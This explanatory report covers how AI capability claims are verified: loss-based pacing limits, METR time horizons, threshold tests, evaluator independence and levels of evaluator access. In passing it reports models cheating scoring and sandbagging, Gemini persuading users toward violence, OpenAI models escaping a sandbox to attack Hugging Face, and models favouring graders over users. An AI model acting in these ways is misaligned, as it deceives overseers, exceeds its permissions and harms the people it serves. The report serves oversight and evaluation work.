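In late November 2026, Ivanov tried to estimate how fast models improve when loss stays the same (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*). Ivanov measured the loss of the base model behind each of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula using that loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

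At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast as progress overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov points out that this slowdown might still be worthwhile.

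As Ivanov says, it is uncertain whether this does carry over. The models in the study were developed without a limit. Under one, companies would move staff and computing power into post-training, and progress there might speed up. Many open-weight developers can also train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of their gains may come from pretraining done elsewhere. Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o and o3, which came out less than a year apart, differ by 22 points at almost the same loss in the OpenAI figures. That is about three times Ivanov's annual rate if the two indices use similar scales. The jump came from the arrival of reasoning models, which may have been a one-time event, and Ivanov's sample starts after it.

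### Private test texts and a shared one

OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Kaplan says only their shapes are comparable. Loss is much lower on predictable text, such as routine computer code, than on poetry, so a loss of 0.9 on one company's sample could be a better result than 0.8 on another's.

A second problem is that the loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 900 for each. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, the losses are 0.90 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind.

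No general formula converts one company's losses into another's. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) found that the pretraining data and the tokenizer affect how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on other texts and its performance on tasks. Companies keep both the data and the tokenizer secret.

An independent body could hold one test text for everybody. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily. The text would have to be written after the models' training data ended, as Ivanov's was, so that models aren't tested on passages they have already seen. It should also draw on several sources, because Ivanov's mixtures of code, web text and other material gave similar results, while single datasets agreed with one another less reliably.

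The body would also need access to the raw models, which companies rarely release. Its staff would have to run the test inside each company or replace the text each time a developer saw it. Outsiders could then compare raw models and check whether a company had stayed within an agreed limit. They still couldn't infer that two models with equal losses were equally capable, because of the differences in data that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found and everything that happens after pretraining.

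A shared text wouldn't stop a determined developer from cheating either. Larsen and colleagues, like Ivanov, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z because it gives zero probability to any token containing one. A single such token in the test would make the model's loss infinite, however capable it was. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but subtler versions probably exist. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to recover anything the developer had hidden. They concede that it may be unclear what counts as cheating if a company uses an unusual tokenizer or trains its model for something other than predicting the next token.

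Loss also has a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki lists among the proposal's difficulties that no one knows how high this floor is. As models approach the floor, differences in loss will shrink, and a tiny improvement might reflect a large gain in ability or none at all.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR developed a measure that is easier to picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then ran models on them. If a model succeeds at 90% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 15% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the model's working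 time, which may be only minutes. A business that needs work to be right 99% of the time can rely on the model only for much shorter tasks.

An outside evaluator can calculate a time horizon for any public model if it can afford to pay people to do the same tasks for comparison. A developer could inflate the result by training on similar tasks, and a model may find ways to cheat the scoring. METR uses automated monitors to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance.

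The bigger problem is running out of hard tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that by February even an enlarged set was nearly saturated. When a model completes almost every task, METR can say that the model's horizon is longer than the tasks, but not whether it is 20 hours or 200. Longer tasks are expensive to time. If three experts each spend 200 hours on a task at an assumed $100 an hour, timing it costs $60,000, and fifty such tasks would cost $3 million.

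### METR's November update

In November 2026, METR published a new round of tests of abilities that matter for AI research, in which Kinniment and colleagues evaluated publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added more open-ended work and tasks that they estimated would take people far longer than the old ones.

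Models' ability kept growing exponentially on tasks with results that a computer can check. They did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. In one, they had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

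The update shows why this kind of ability is getting harder to measure. When a task is too long to time, its place on the scale depends on someone's estimate. When a task has no checkable answer, experts have to grade it, which is slow, and a second verifier may grade it differently. Choosing a promising research direction has both problems, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. The evidence is weakest for abilities of this kind, and a developer's claim that its models can't yet replace its researchers rests largely on them.

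An alternative is to measure how productive people are when they use AI, but this also has problems. METR used to compare software developers working with and without AI, but according to its progress report, that method is now unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up. Others were running several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took.

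METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that didn't require anyone to work without AI. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them all eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design could be repeated with each new model. But the pilot covered only one task, and it compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

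### A pass-or-fail test for one danger

The measures so far describe general ability, but company safety policies usually focus on specific dangerous abilities. Under these policies, as the Frontier Model Forum describes them, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Evaluators then test for those abilities, for example by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't, as described earlier.

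Such tests often don't give a clear pass or fail. Suppose 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 24 of 50 succeed with it. The model raised the success rate by 28 percentage points, but because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 46. If the policy's threshold is 25 points, the trial can't establish whether the model exceeds it. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but volunteers, specialists and safe stand-ins for dangerous materials are all expensive.

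Few outsiders can run a trial like this, and they would usually need a version of the model without its normal safeguards. A developer could get the answer it wanted by recruiting weak participants, allowing too little time or wording the threshold vaguely. Fixing the threshold and the procedure before anyone sees the results prevents some of this. Once models pass the test, it doesn't show how far beyond the threshold they are, so evaluators need a higher threshold and a harder test.

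### Which measure suits which claim

| Claim | Most suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model is the most capable available | A public index, with its margin of error | Training on the benchmarks |
| The developer has stayed within an agreed pretraining limit | Loss on a shared, independently held text | Leaves out post-training |
| The model can work on long projects without help | Time horizon | Too few long tasks with reliable timings |
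| The model speeds up AI research | Trials with researchers, plus open-ended tasks | Small samples and subjective grading |
| The model has, or lacks, one dangerous ability | A threshold test for that ability | Cost, and doubt about whether testers got the model's best performance |

A general measure can still save work when verifiers check a claim that a model lacks a capability. If the model scores 20 points below one that recently proved incapable in a thorough weapons test, another full trial may not be worth the money, unless the weaker model has had special training in biology. An index is suitable for this comparison because it includes the effects of post-training. Loss leaves them out, so a verifier using loss alone would have treated o1 as no more capable than GPT-4o.

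Agreements to slow AI development need several measures at once, because a company limited on one measure can still advance on another. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants to combine an index score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether models can evade safety monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded outside auditors would check the figures for models that the public can't use. The parties would have to agree on the measures, the test conditions and the acceptable margins of error before there were any results, because otherwise each company could report whichever figure made its model look safest.

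## Choosing the evaluator: organisations, money and independence

Few organisations can test a frontier model in depth, and nearly all of them depend on developers for access, money or both. Anyone who relies on an evaluation therefore needs to know who paid for it and what the evaluator stood to lose by reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

### Who does the work

Nonprofits do much of the most detailed outside testing. METR measures time horizons and studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. SecureBio tests for biological risks. Transluce builds automated tools for monitoring agents and examining models, and says in its appeal for donations that developers used them to help align Claude 4. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits (Fortune, 2026),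 and it has since audited Google DeepMind.

Apollo Research looks for *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In January 2026 it changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said it could not meet the growing demand for its evaluations as a nonprofit. It has raised money from investors and reserved board seats for directors who are allowed to put its mission ahead of other considerations. It also sells Watcher, a tool for monitoring coding agents. Evaluations are now only its second research priority, behind the study of how scheming arises, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

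Benchmark operators include Epoch AI, a nonprofit, and Artificial Analysis, a company. They mostly test public models, so they rarely need a developer's permission. Academic groups, which usually have the same public access, design many of the tests and methods that others use. The British and American government institutes test some models before release.

Most details below come from the organisations' own pages. Transluce's staff count comes from Built In's undated company profile, *Transluce*.

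| Organisation | Staff | Money | Developers it has worked with |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No published headcount; names at least 25 technical staff | Donations, with about $71 million committed in the six months to August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon |
| Apollo Research | No published headcount | Fees, investors and some donations; no published revenue | "All major labs" in 2025, by its own account |
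| Transluce | 20 | Donations | Users of its tools include the developers of Claude 4 |
| Epoch AI | No headcount on its funding page | A $22.7 million grant in October 2026, plus paid projects | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic |

These categories overlap. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors, and METR also advises the European AI Office under a contract.

### Practice in December 2025 and since

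Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment of frontier AI as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators then had no more access than an ordinary user.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could redact their own confidential information but had no right to approve the report. By October 2026, Anthropic had six METR employees working in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

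Contract terms have also begun to converge. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the terms on which evaluators work, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The table lists the survey's seven dimensions alongside these and other changes.

| Dimension | December 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse; some system cards did not name the evaluators | METR has published several reviews of companies' risk reports |
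| Access | Mostly the public interface | A few evaluators have used unreleased models and internal information |
| Rigour | Effort and methods varied widely, and few published a detailed account of how harm might occur | METR set out such an account for AI agents inside companies |
| Standardisation | Confidential contracts, each with its own terms | AEF-1 has its first adopters |
| Continuous monitoring | One-off snapshots | METR reviewed Anthropic's February and August risk reports and planned to repeat its spring exercise |
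| Scope | Mostly models, seldom company practices | METR tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents |
| Scale and independence | Voluntary, with few developers taking part and evaluators reliant on their goodwill | METR has far more money, but participation is still voluntary |

Nearly all of these changes involve METR and a handful of developers. The typical evaluation may have changed much less.

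### How conflicts of interest arise

Payment is the most obvious conflict of interest. Apollo Research generally charges developers the market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

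These rules remove the crudest incentives, but an evaluator may still hope for repeat business. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied audits in nine industries and described auditors chosen by the company they audit as "lenient for re-selection". Auditors appointed by a public body have a reason to do good work, because it gets them reappointed.

METR takes no money from AI companies and no longer accepts donations from frontier companies' employees. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described an earlier policy that allowed employee donations, except from senior decision-makers, and kept them below half of METR's funding.

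METR and AVERI both receive support from developers. METR uses large amounts of free model access. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts model usage credits from six companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These credits are worth money, and a developer can stop supplying them.

Control over access may matter even more than money. METR was unusually open about this in its spring report. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out. METR acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships affected how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment. Those can be sound editorial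 reasons, but an evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about staying on good terms with the company.

METR has nevertheless criticised a developer publicly and kept its access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. That part of the report relied on a survey about model use, which METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. Five months later, Anthropic let METR's staff into its offices. This is encouraging, though it is only one developer's response to one criticism.

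The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. Gyges is right that METR's authority is revocable, and neither more money nor stricter rules about friendships would fix that.

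People also move between these organisations. One example in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of the evaluator METR, who was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Dattani also co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works on insuring AI. Another of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and now runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

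An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to offend it, and one who used to work there may still own its shares. But banning moves between developers and evaluators would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. These people are already expensive to hire, with one METR job advertisement offering $286,000 to $503,000 a year. Brundage and colleagues instead propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction.

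Bak-Coleman's broader complaint is that many evaluators grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI catastrophe as a major cause. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have attacked evaluators over the same ties. Donors who fear catastrophe and developers who want to launch a product would tend to bias an evaluator in opposite directions. A finding that a model is safe is therefore more convincing from an evaluator whose donors expect danger than from one the developer pays. The reverse is true of an alarming finding. This is only a rule of thumb, because some developers share the donors' fears, and a donor may trust one developer more than another.

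### Who should pay

AI developers can pay for their own evaluations, as audited companies do in many industries. The company that creates the need for the work then bears its cost, and funding grows with demand. But evaluators who hope for repeat business have a reason to be lenient, particularly when the developer also chooses the evaluator.

Under a **levy**, developers would still pay for evaluation but would no longer choose the evaluator. Each company would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to appoint evaluators. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, and the AI Safety Fund is a small precedent. It has received over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists since late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A levy could raise far more. At 0.1% of spending on computing,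 it would bring in about $40 million a year from Anthropic alone, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the company's spending.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this approach experimentally on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a study published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that a levy would work without the random assignment and rechecks. AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than chimney emissions.

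**Philanthropy** lets an evaluator criticise a developer without losing income, but donors choose what to support and can stop giving. The money can also come mostly from one donor. Grants from Coefficient Giving make up about 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. Epoch AI also does paid work for developers and holds some AI and semiconductor shares, though it discloses both and asks for full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

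Donors sometimes pay for work that governments need. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, a nonprofit developing tests of manipulation for the European AI Office. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when the user made it directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate by more than 50 percentage points.

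Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to want accurate results. Brundage told Fortune that insurers might require audits before covering AI companies or businesses that depend on AI. But an insurer has little reason to pay for tests of dangers that its policies exclude, or of dangers so large that it could never pay the claims.

The **state** can pay for evaluations that have no commercial customer, and it doesn't need a developer's business. But it has its own interests, such as helping a national company compete. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical testing, especially where evaluators need a model's weights or other internal information. They would have private firms, under public oversight, do most governance and security audits, along with tests that use only a model's outputs. Brundage and colleagues prefer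 private auditors for most of the work, because governments struggle to keep specialists and because private auditing spreads power more widely.

The best arrangement probably depends on the claim. Checking marketing claims about coding scores doesn't require public money. A levy, with evaluators appointed independently, looks strongest for claims that keep a dangerous model on the market, because the developer can't reward a favourable result with more work. Nobody has yet set up such a scheme on the necessary scale, so philanthropy is the best available source of money for evaluators who must be free to criticise a developer.

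### Lessons from financial auditing

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. A partner who challenged the accounts would have put both the audit fees and the other income at risk.

In 2002, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act stopped auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI evaluation, called an "auditor of auditors". A nonprofit would set the standards, subject to final approval by the government, and could revoke an evaluator's accreditation.

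Having an overseer for auditors helps, but it doesn't guarantee good audits. Germany had an overseer when the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, after €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out not to exist. The auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years, relying on documents from Wirecard and a trustee when it could have asked a bank to confirm the balances. An AI evaluator makes the same mistake if it accepts a developer's test logs when it could run the tests itself.

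The analogy with financial auditing fails in several ways. An accountant can ask a bank how much money is in an account, but no comparable authority knows what a model can do. Accountants also follow detailed rules developed over decades, while AI evaluators still disagree about what to measure.

A large audit firm has thousands of possible clients and can survive losing one. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so an evaluator that offends two of them may lose much of its access. There are also few expert evaluators, so an overseer that banned one could remove a large part of the world's capacity to do the work.

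A listed American company must publicly disclose when its auditor leaves, along with certain disagreements between them. The companies in METR's pilot could leave without outsiders knowing. AI evaluators could adopt a similar disclosure rule now, without waiting for agreement on how to measure capability.

### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluators. They set out five minimum conditions:

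1. **Independence.** Frontier companies don't own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant commercial business with it and don't make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses its conflicts.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company embeds more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and lets them report their disagreements.
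3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators are safe from retaliatory lawsuits over unflattering findings and can be confident that their funding will continue.
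5. **Access.** Evaluators get access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

The first condition allows a developer to pay for an evaluation, but not to have other significant business with the evaluator. Apollo Research could come to find this condition difficult to meet, because it is offering Watcher first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. A large sale to a developer that it also evaluates would resemble Andersen's non-audit work for Enron.

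The conditions include no cooling-off period for staff, and they address the shared donors that concern Bak-Coleman only through the general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts. The letter is also voluntary, and many of its signatories would benefit from the access and funding it requests. That is a reason for somebody else to enforce the rules, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Accreditation could turn some of these conditions into requirements. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities, so that approval to test cybersecurity wouldn't cover biology. A certificate would help customers who can't judge an evaluator themselves. It could also protect established organisations from newcomers if the requirements reward paperwork more than skill. A practical examination would reduce that danger. For example, candidates could test a model with a hidden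 ability known to the examiners, and fail if they didn't find it.

### A few expert evaluators or many

The first reason to have only a few evaluators is that expertise is scarce. Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming. It wants outsiders to conduct "training-run assessments", in which they study checkpoints, reward signals and training data from the period leading up to a release. Few people can do this work, and a team that has examined several developers' training runs will be better at spotting an unusual one.

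Security is another reason, because each organisation with deep access is one more target for thieves. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident.

Using more evaluators would make it less likely that they all miss the same thing. If each team has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, three teams working independently will all miss it about 3% of the time. If they share the same methods and assumptions, the figure could stay close to 30%. The overlaps that Bak-Coleman describes matter even if everyone acts in good faith, because organisations with the same donors, advisers and training may have the same blind spots.

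A larger market also gives developers more chances to choose a lenient evaluator. A company could hire five and publish only the most favourable report, which could leave the public less informed even if the company learned more from the extra evaluations. To prevent this, developers would have to disclose every evaluator they hired, including any whose work ended early.

A reasonable compromise is to give a few well-protected organisations deep access and let many others test the public product. For the most serious claims, at least two of the organisations with deep access should have different donors and methods.

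### Selecting an evaluator for a claim

Take the claim that a new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. A regulator or large customer could choose an evaluator as follows:

1. **List the skills that the test requires.** This one needs biologists, people who can run trials with novices and engineers who can draw out a model's best performance. A benchmark operator would be enough for a claim about a coding score.
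2. **Ask for evidence of similar work.** The evaluator should have published methods and, ideally, have found a dangerous ability that others had missed.
3. **Check the money.** Ask for all recent income from the developer, including free credits and product sales, and for the names of the largest donors. Reject any fee that depends on the result.
4. **Check the people.** Exclude staff who own shares in the developer, have close personal ties to its employees, recently worked there or are seeking a job there.
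5. **Read the contract.** Find out who can end the work, who can redact the report and whether the public would learn of an early exit.
6. **Look for an unwelcome finding.** An evaluator that has published criticism of a paying client or a company that gives it access has shown some independence. A new organisation may not have had the chance, so its contract and funding deserve closer attention.
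7. **Add a second evaluator if an error would be very costly.** Choose one with different donors and methods, and have both commit to publishing before they see any results.

If the developer insists on choosing the evaluator, the regulator can ask for three qualified nominees and pick one at random. A lenient report then does less to help an evaluator win the next contract, provided that all three nominees are good enough to find any problems.

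## Getting access: from the public interface to work inside the company

Even after a customer or regulator has chosen an evaluator, the developer controls how much the evaluator can see. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published in 2024 by Stephen Casper and many co-authors, started the current debate about this. With *black-box access*, an evaluator can only send requests to a model and read its answers. With *white-box access*, the evaluator can also examine and change the model's weights and the activity inside the network as it runs. *Grey-box access* gives the evaluator only some internal information.

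Access grows in steps, from using the public product to working inside the company. Each step lets the evaluator check new claims, but it also takes more of the developer's staff time, weakens its security or exposes more of its confidential information.

### The public interface

Anyone with an account can test a released model. This is enough to check claims about the product, such as a benchmark score or whether its filters block a certain request, and it requires almost nothing from the developer. An evaluator who signs up as an ordinary customer is also less likely to get special treatment, because the developer doesn't know which account is the evaluator's.

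But safeguards can hide the underlying model's capabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on the number of requests may also prevent an evaluator from making enough attempts for a statistically meaningful result. And testing starts only after release, when a dangerous model may already have done harm.

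### Early access

Some developers give evaluators private access to a model before release. Evaluators still see only the model's answers, but their results can influence the decision to release it. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, plan laboratory work, attack computer systems and deceive its overseers.

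Early access takes up staff time and can delay a launch, so developers often keep it short. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues describe longer assessments, of more than 20 working days. Evaluators need the extra time to design tests for the specific model, fix the ones that don't work and repeat the rest. If a set of long tasks takes two days to run, an evaluator with five days can run it twice. If a faulty tool spoils the first run, the evaluator gets only one valid run and has no time to try better prompts.

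In June 2026, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR couldn't set an upper bound on its abilities. METR still judged that it was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would want stronger evidence.

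### Versions without safeguards

Developers can also provide a "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows instructions without refusing, and switch off the filters around it. An evaluator can then check claims that the model itself lacks a dangerous ability, and claims about how well the safeguards work. Suppose the public product completes 2 of 100 hacking tasks and the helpful-only version completes 60. The model has the ability, so the developer's case for safety depends on the safeguards, and the evaluator should spend the remaining time trying to bypass them.

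A helpful-only model is one of the riskier things a developer can share. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use one to carry out a cyberattack. Someone who has studied the filters also knows their weaknesses, and that information would be valuable to criminals if it leaked. A developer can reduce these risks by logging every request or requiring evaluators to work on its premises.

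### Visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Users often see only a summary. An evaluator who can read the full text has a better chance of telling whether a model failed because it couldn't do a task or because it decided not to try. The reasoning may also show that the model suspected it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues still class access to the chain of thought as black-box access, since the evaluator reads only text the model produced.

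The risk to the developer is mainly commercial, because a competitor could train its own model on the reasoning. The evaluator also needs to treat the written reasoning with caution, because it may leave out some of what influenced the model's answer.

### Internal documents and staff

Many important claims are about the company itself, such as how well it monitors its own AI agents, and evaluators need access to its documents and staff to check them. In a 2025 review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic, METR used existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

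This work takes a lot of employees' time. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes SecureBio's trial review of the biological and chemical risks in the February report. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, then answered more than 70 further questions over two months. If each answer took three hours, this one part of the report required over 200 hours of specialists' time.

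The documents can change an evaluator's conclusions. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August assessment of the risk from *misaligned* models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. The private version contained real examples of worrying behaviour. It also showed how Anthropic's monitoring had responded, which METR could not have learned by testing a model. After reading this material, METR judged the monitoring weaker than the public information suggested and saw a higher risk that models could sabotage safety research.

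Documents are still the company's own account of itself, so an evaluator should check a sample independently.

### Weights and internal activity

One useful kind of grey-box access lets an evaluator see the probability the model gives each possible next token. The evaluator can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer to calculate how likely the model is to give that answer. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while one who can see the probabilities can calculate its likelihood in a single pass. Even a chance this small matters if the public will make millions of requests. However, the method only works for an answer the evaluator already has, and the model could word the same dangerous idea in many other ways.

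White-box access also lets evaluators *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further. If brief training on a few examples makes the model good at a task it had been failing, it probably already had an ability that earlier prompts failed to bring out. Fine-tuning also shows what a thief could do with stolen weights. Evaluators can examine the network's internal activity too, and Charnock and colleagues cite research in which this helped testers find weaknesses that questions alone had missed. But this activity is still hard to interpret, so most of the practical benefit today probably comes from fine-tuning.

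The weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and even the probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the tools through a controlled interface, so that they can fine-tune or probe the model without holding a copy. Developers can add temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms, all of which other industries already use. These measures protect files better than they protect knowledge, because an evaluator who works for several companies will remember a clever training method and may unintentionally pass it on.

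### Access during training, and what the final checkpoint can't show

A developer could grant all of this access but only to the finished model, in the last week before release. By then, its staff may have been using that model or earlier versions for months without an outside check. Inside the company, AI agents write code and run experiments, sometimes with access to important systems. The company may also never release some of its models, and outsiders who get access only before a release would never examine those.

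According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a combination of its models had exploited a previously unknown security flaw to escape from a *sandbox*, a closed environment for running software safely. The incident led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, Apollo Research used that year's incidents to argue that outside testing is meaningful only if evaluators are embedded in the company. The argument is convincing for failures of this kind, because they can happen during development, before evaluators who wait for the finished model have anything to test.

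Evaluators can also learn little from the final checkpoint about how the model came to behave as it does. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly put the preferences of whatever grades them ahead of users' instructions. An evaluator can measure the strength of that tendency with one checkpoint, but needs several to see whether it is growing and to look for the part of the training that encouraged it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a recent example, an assessment of GPT-5.6 that included comparisons with pre-release checkpoints.

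Another solution is to assess the company on a regular schedule. METR did this in its spring tests of companies' internal models, which weren't tied to any release. This covers internal use, although a model can still appear and cause problems between assessments.

Continuing access is the most burdensome kind for the developer. It exposes training methods while they are still new, and an evaluator may raise concerns halfway through a training run, when stopping would waste the money already spent. It also doesn't replace a test of the finished product, because the last stages of training and the filters added afterwards can change what the product does.

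### Three access levels

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they match to phrases in the code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the code | When it might be suitable |
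|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The levels would give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary. At present, a company can announce that it gave an evaluator "early access" without saying whether that meant a chat window for three days or fine-tuning for a month. The match with the code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the code's standards to change.

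One difficulty with using the levels is that choosing the appropriate amount of access requires judging how far the model's capabilities have jumped, which is partly what the evaluation is supposed to establish. A regulator could first use a simple measure, such as a benchmark index, and require more access whenever the score rises by more than a fixed amount.

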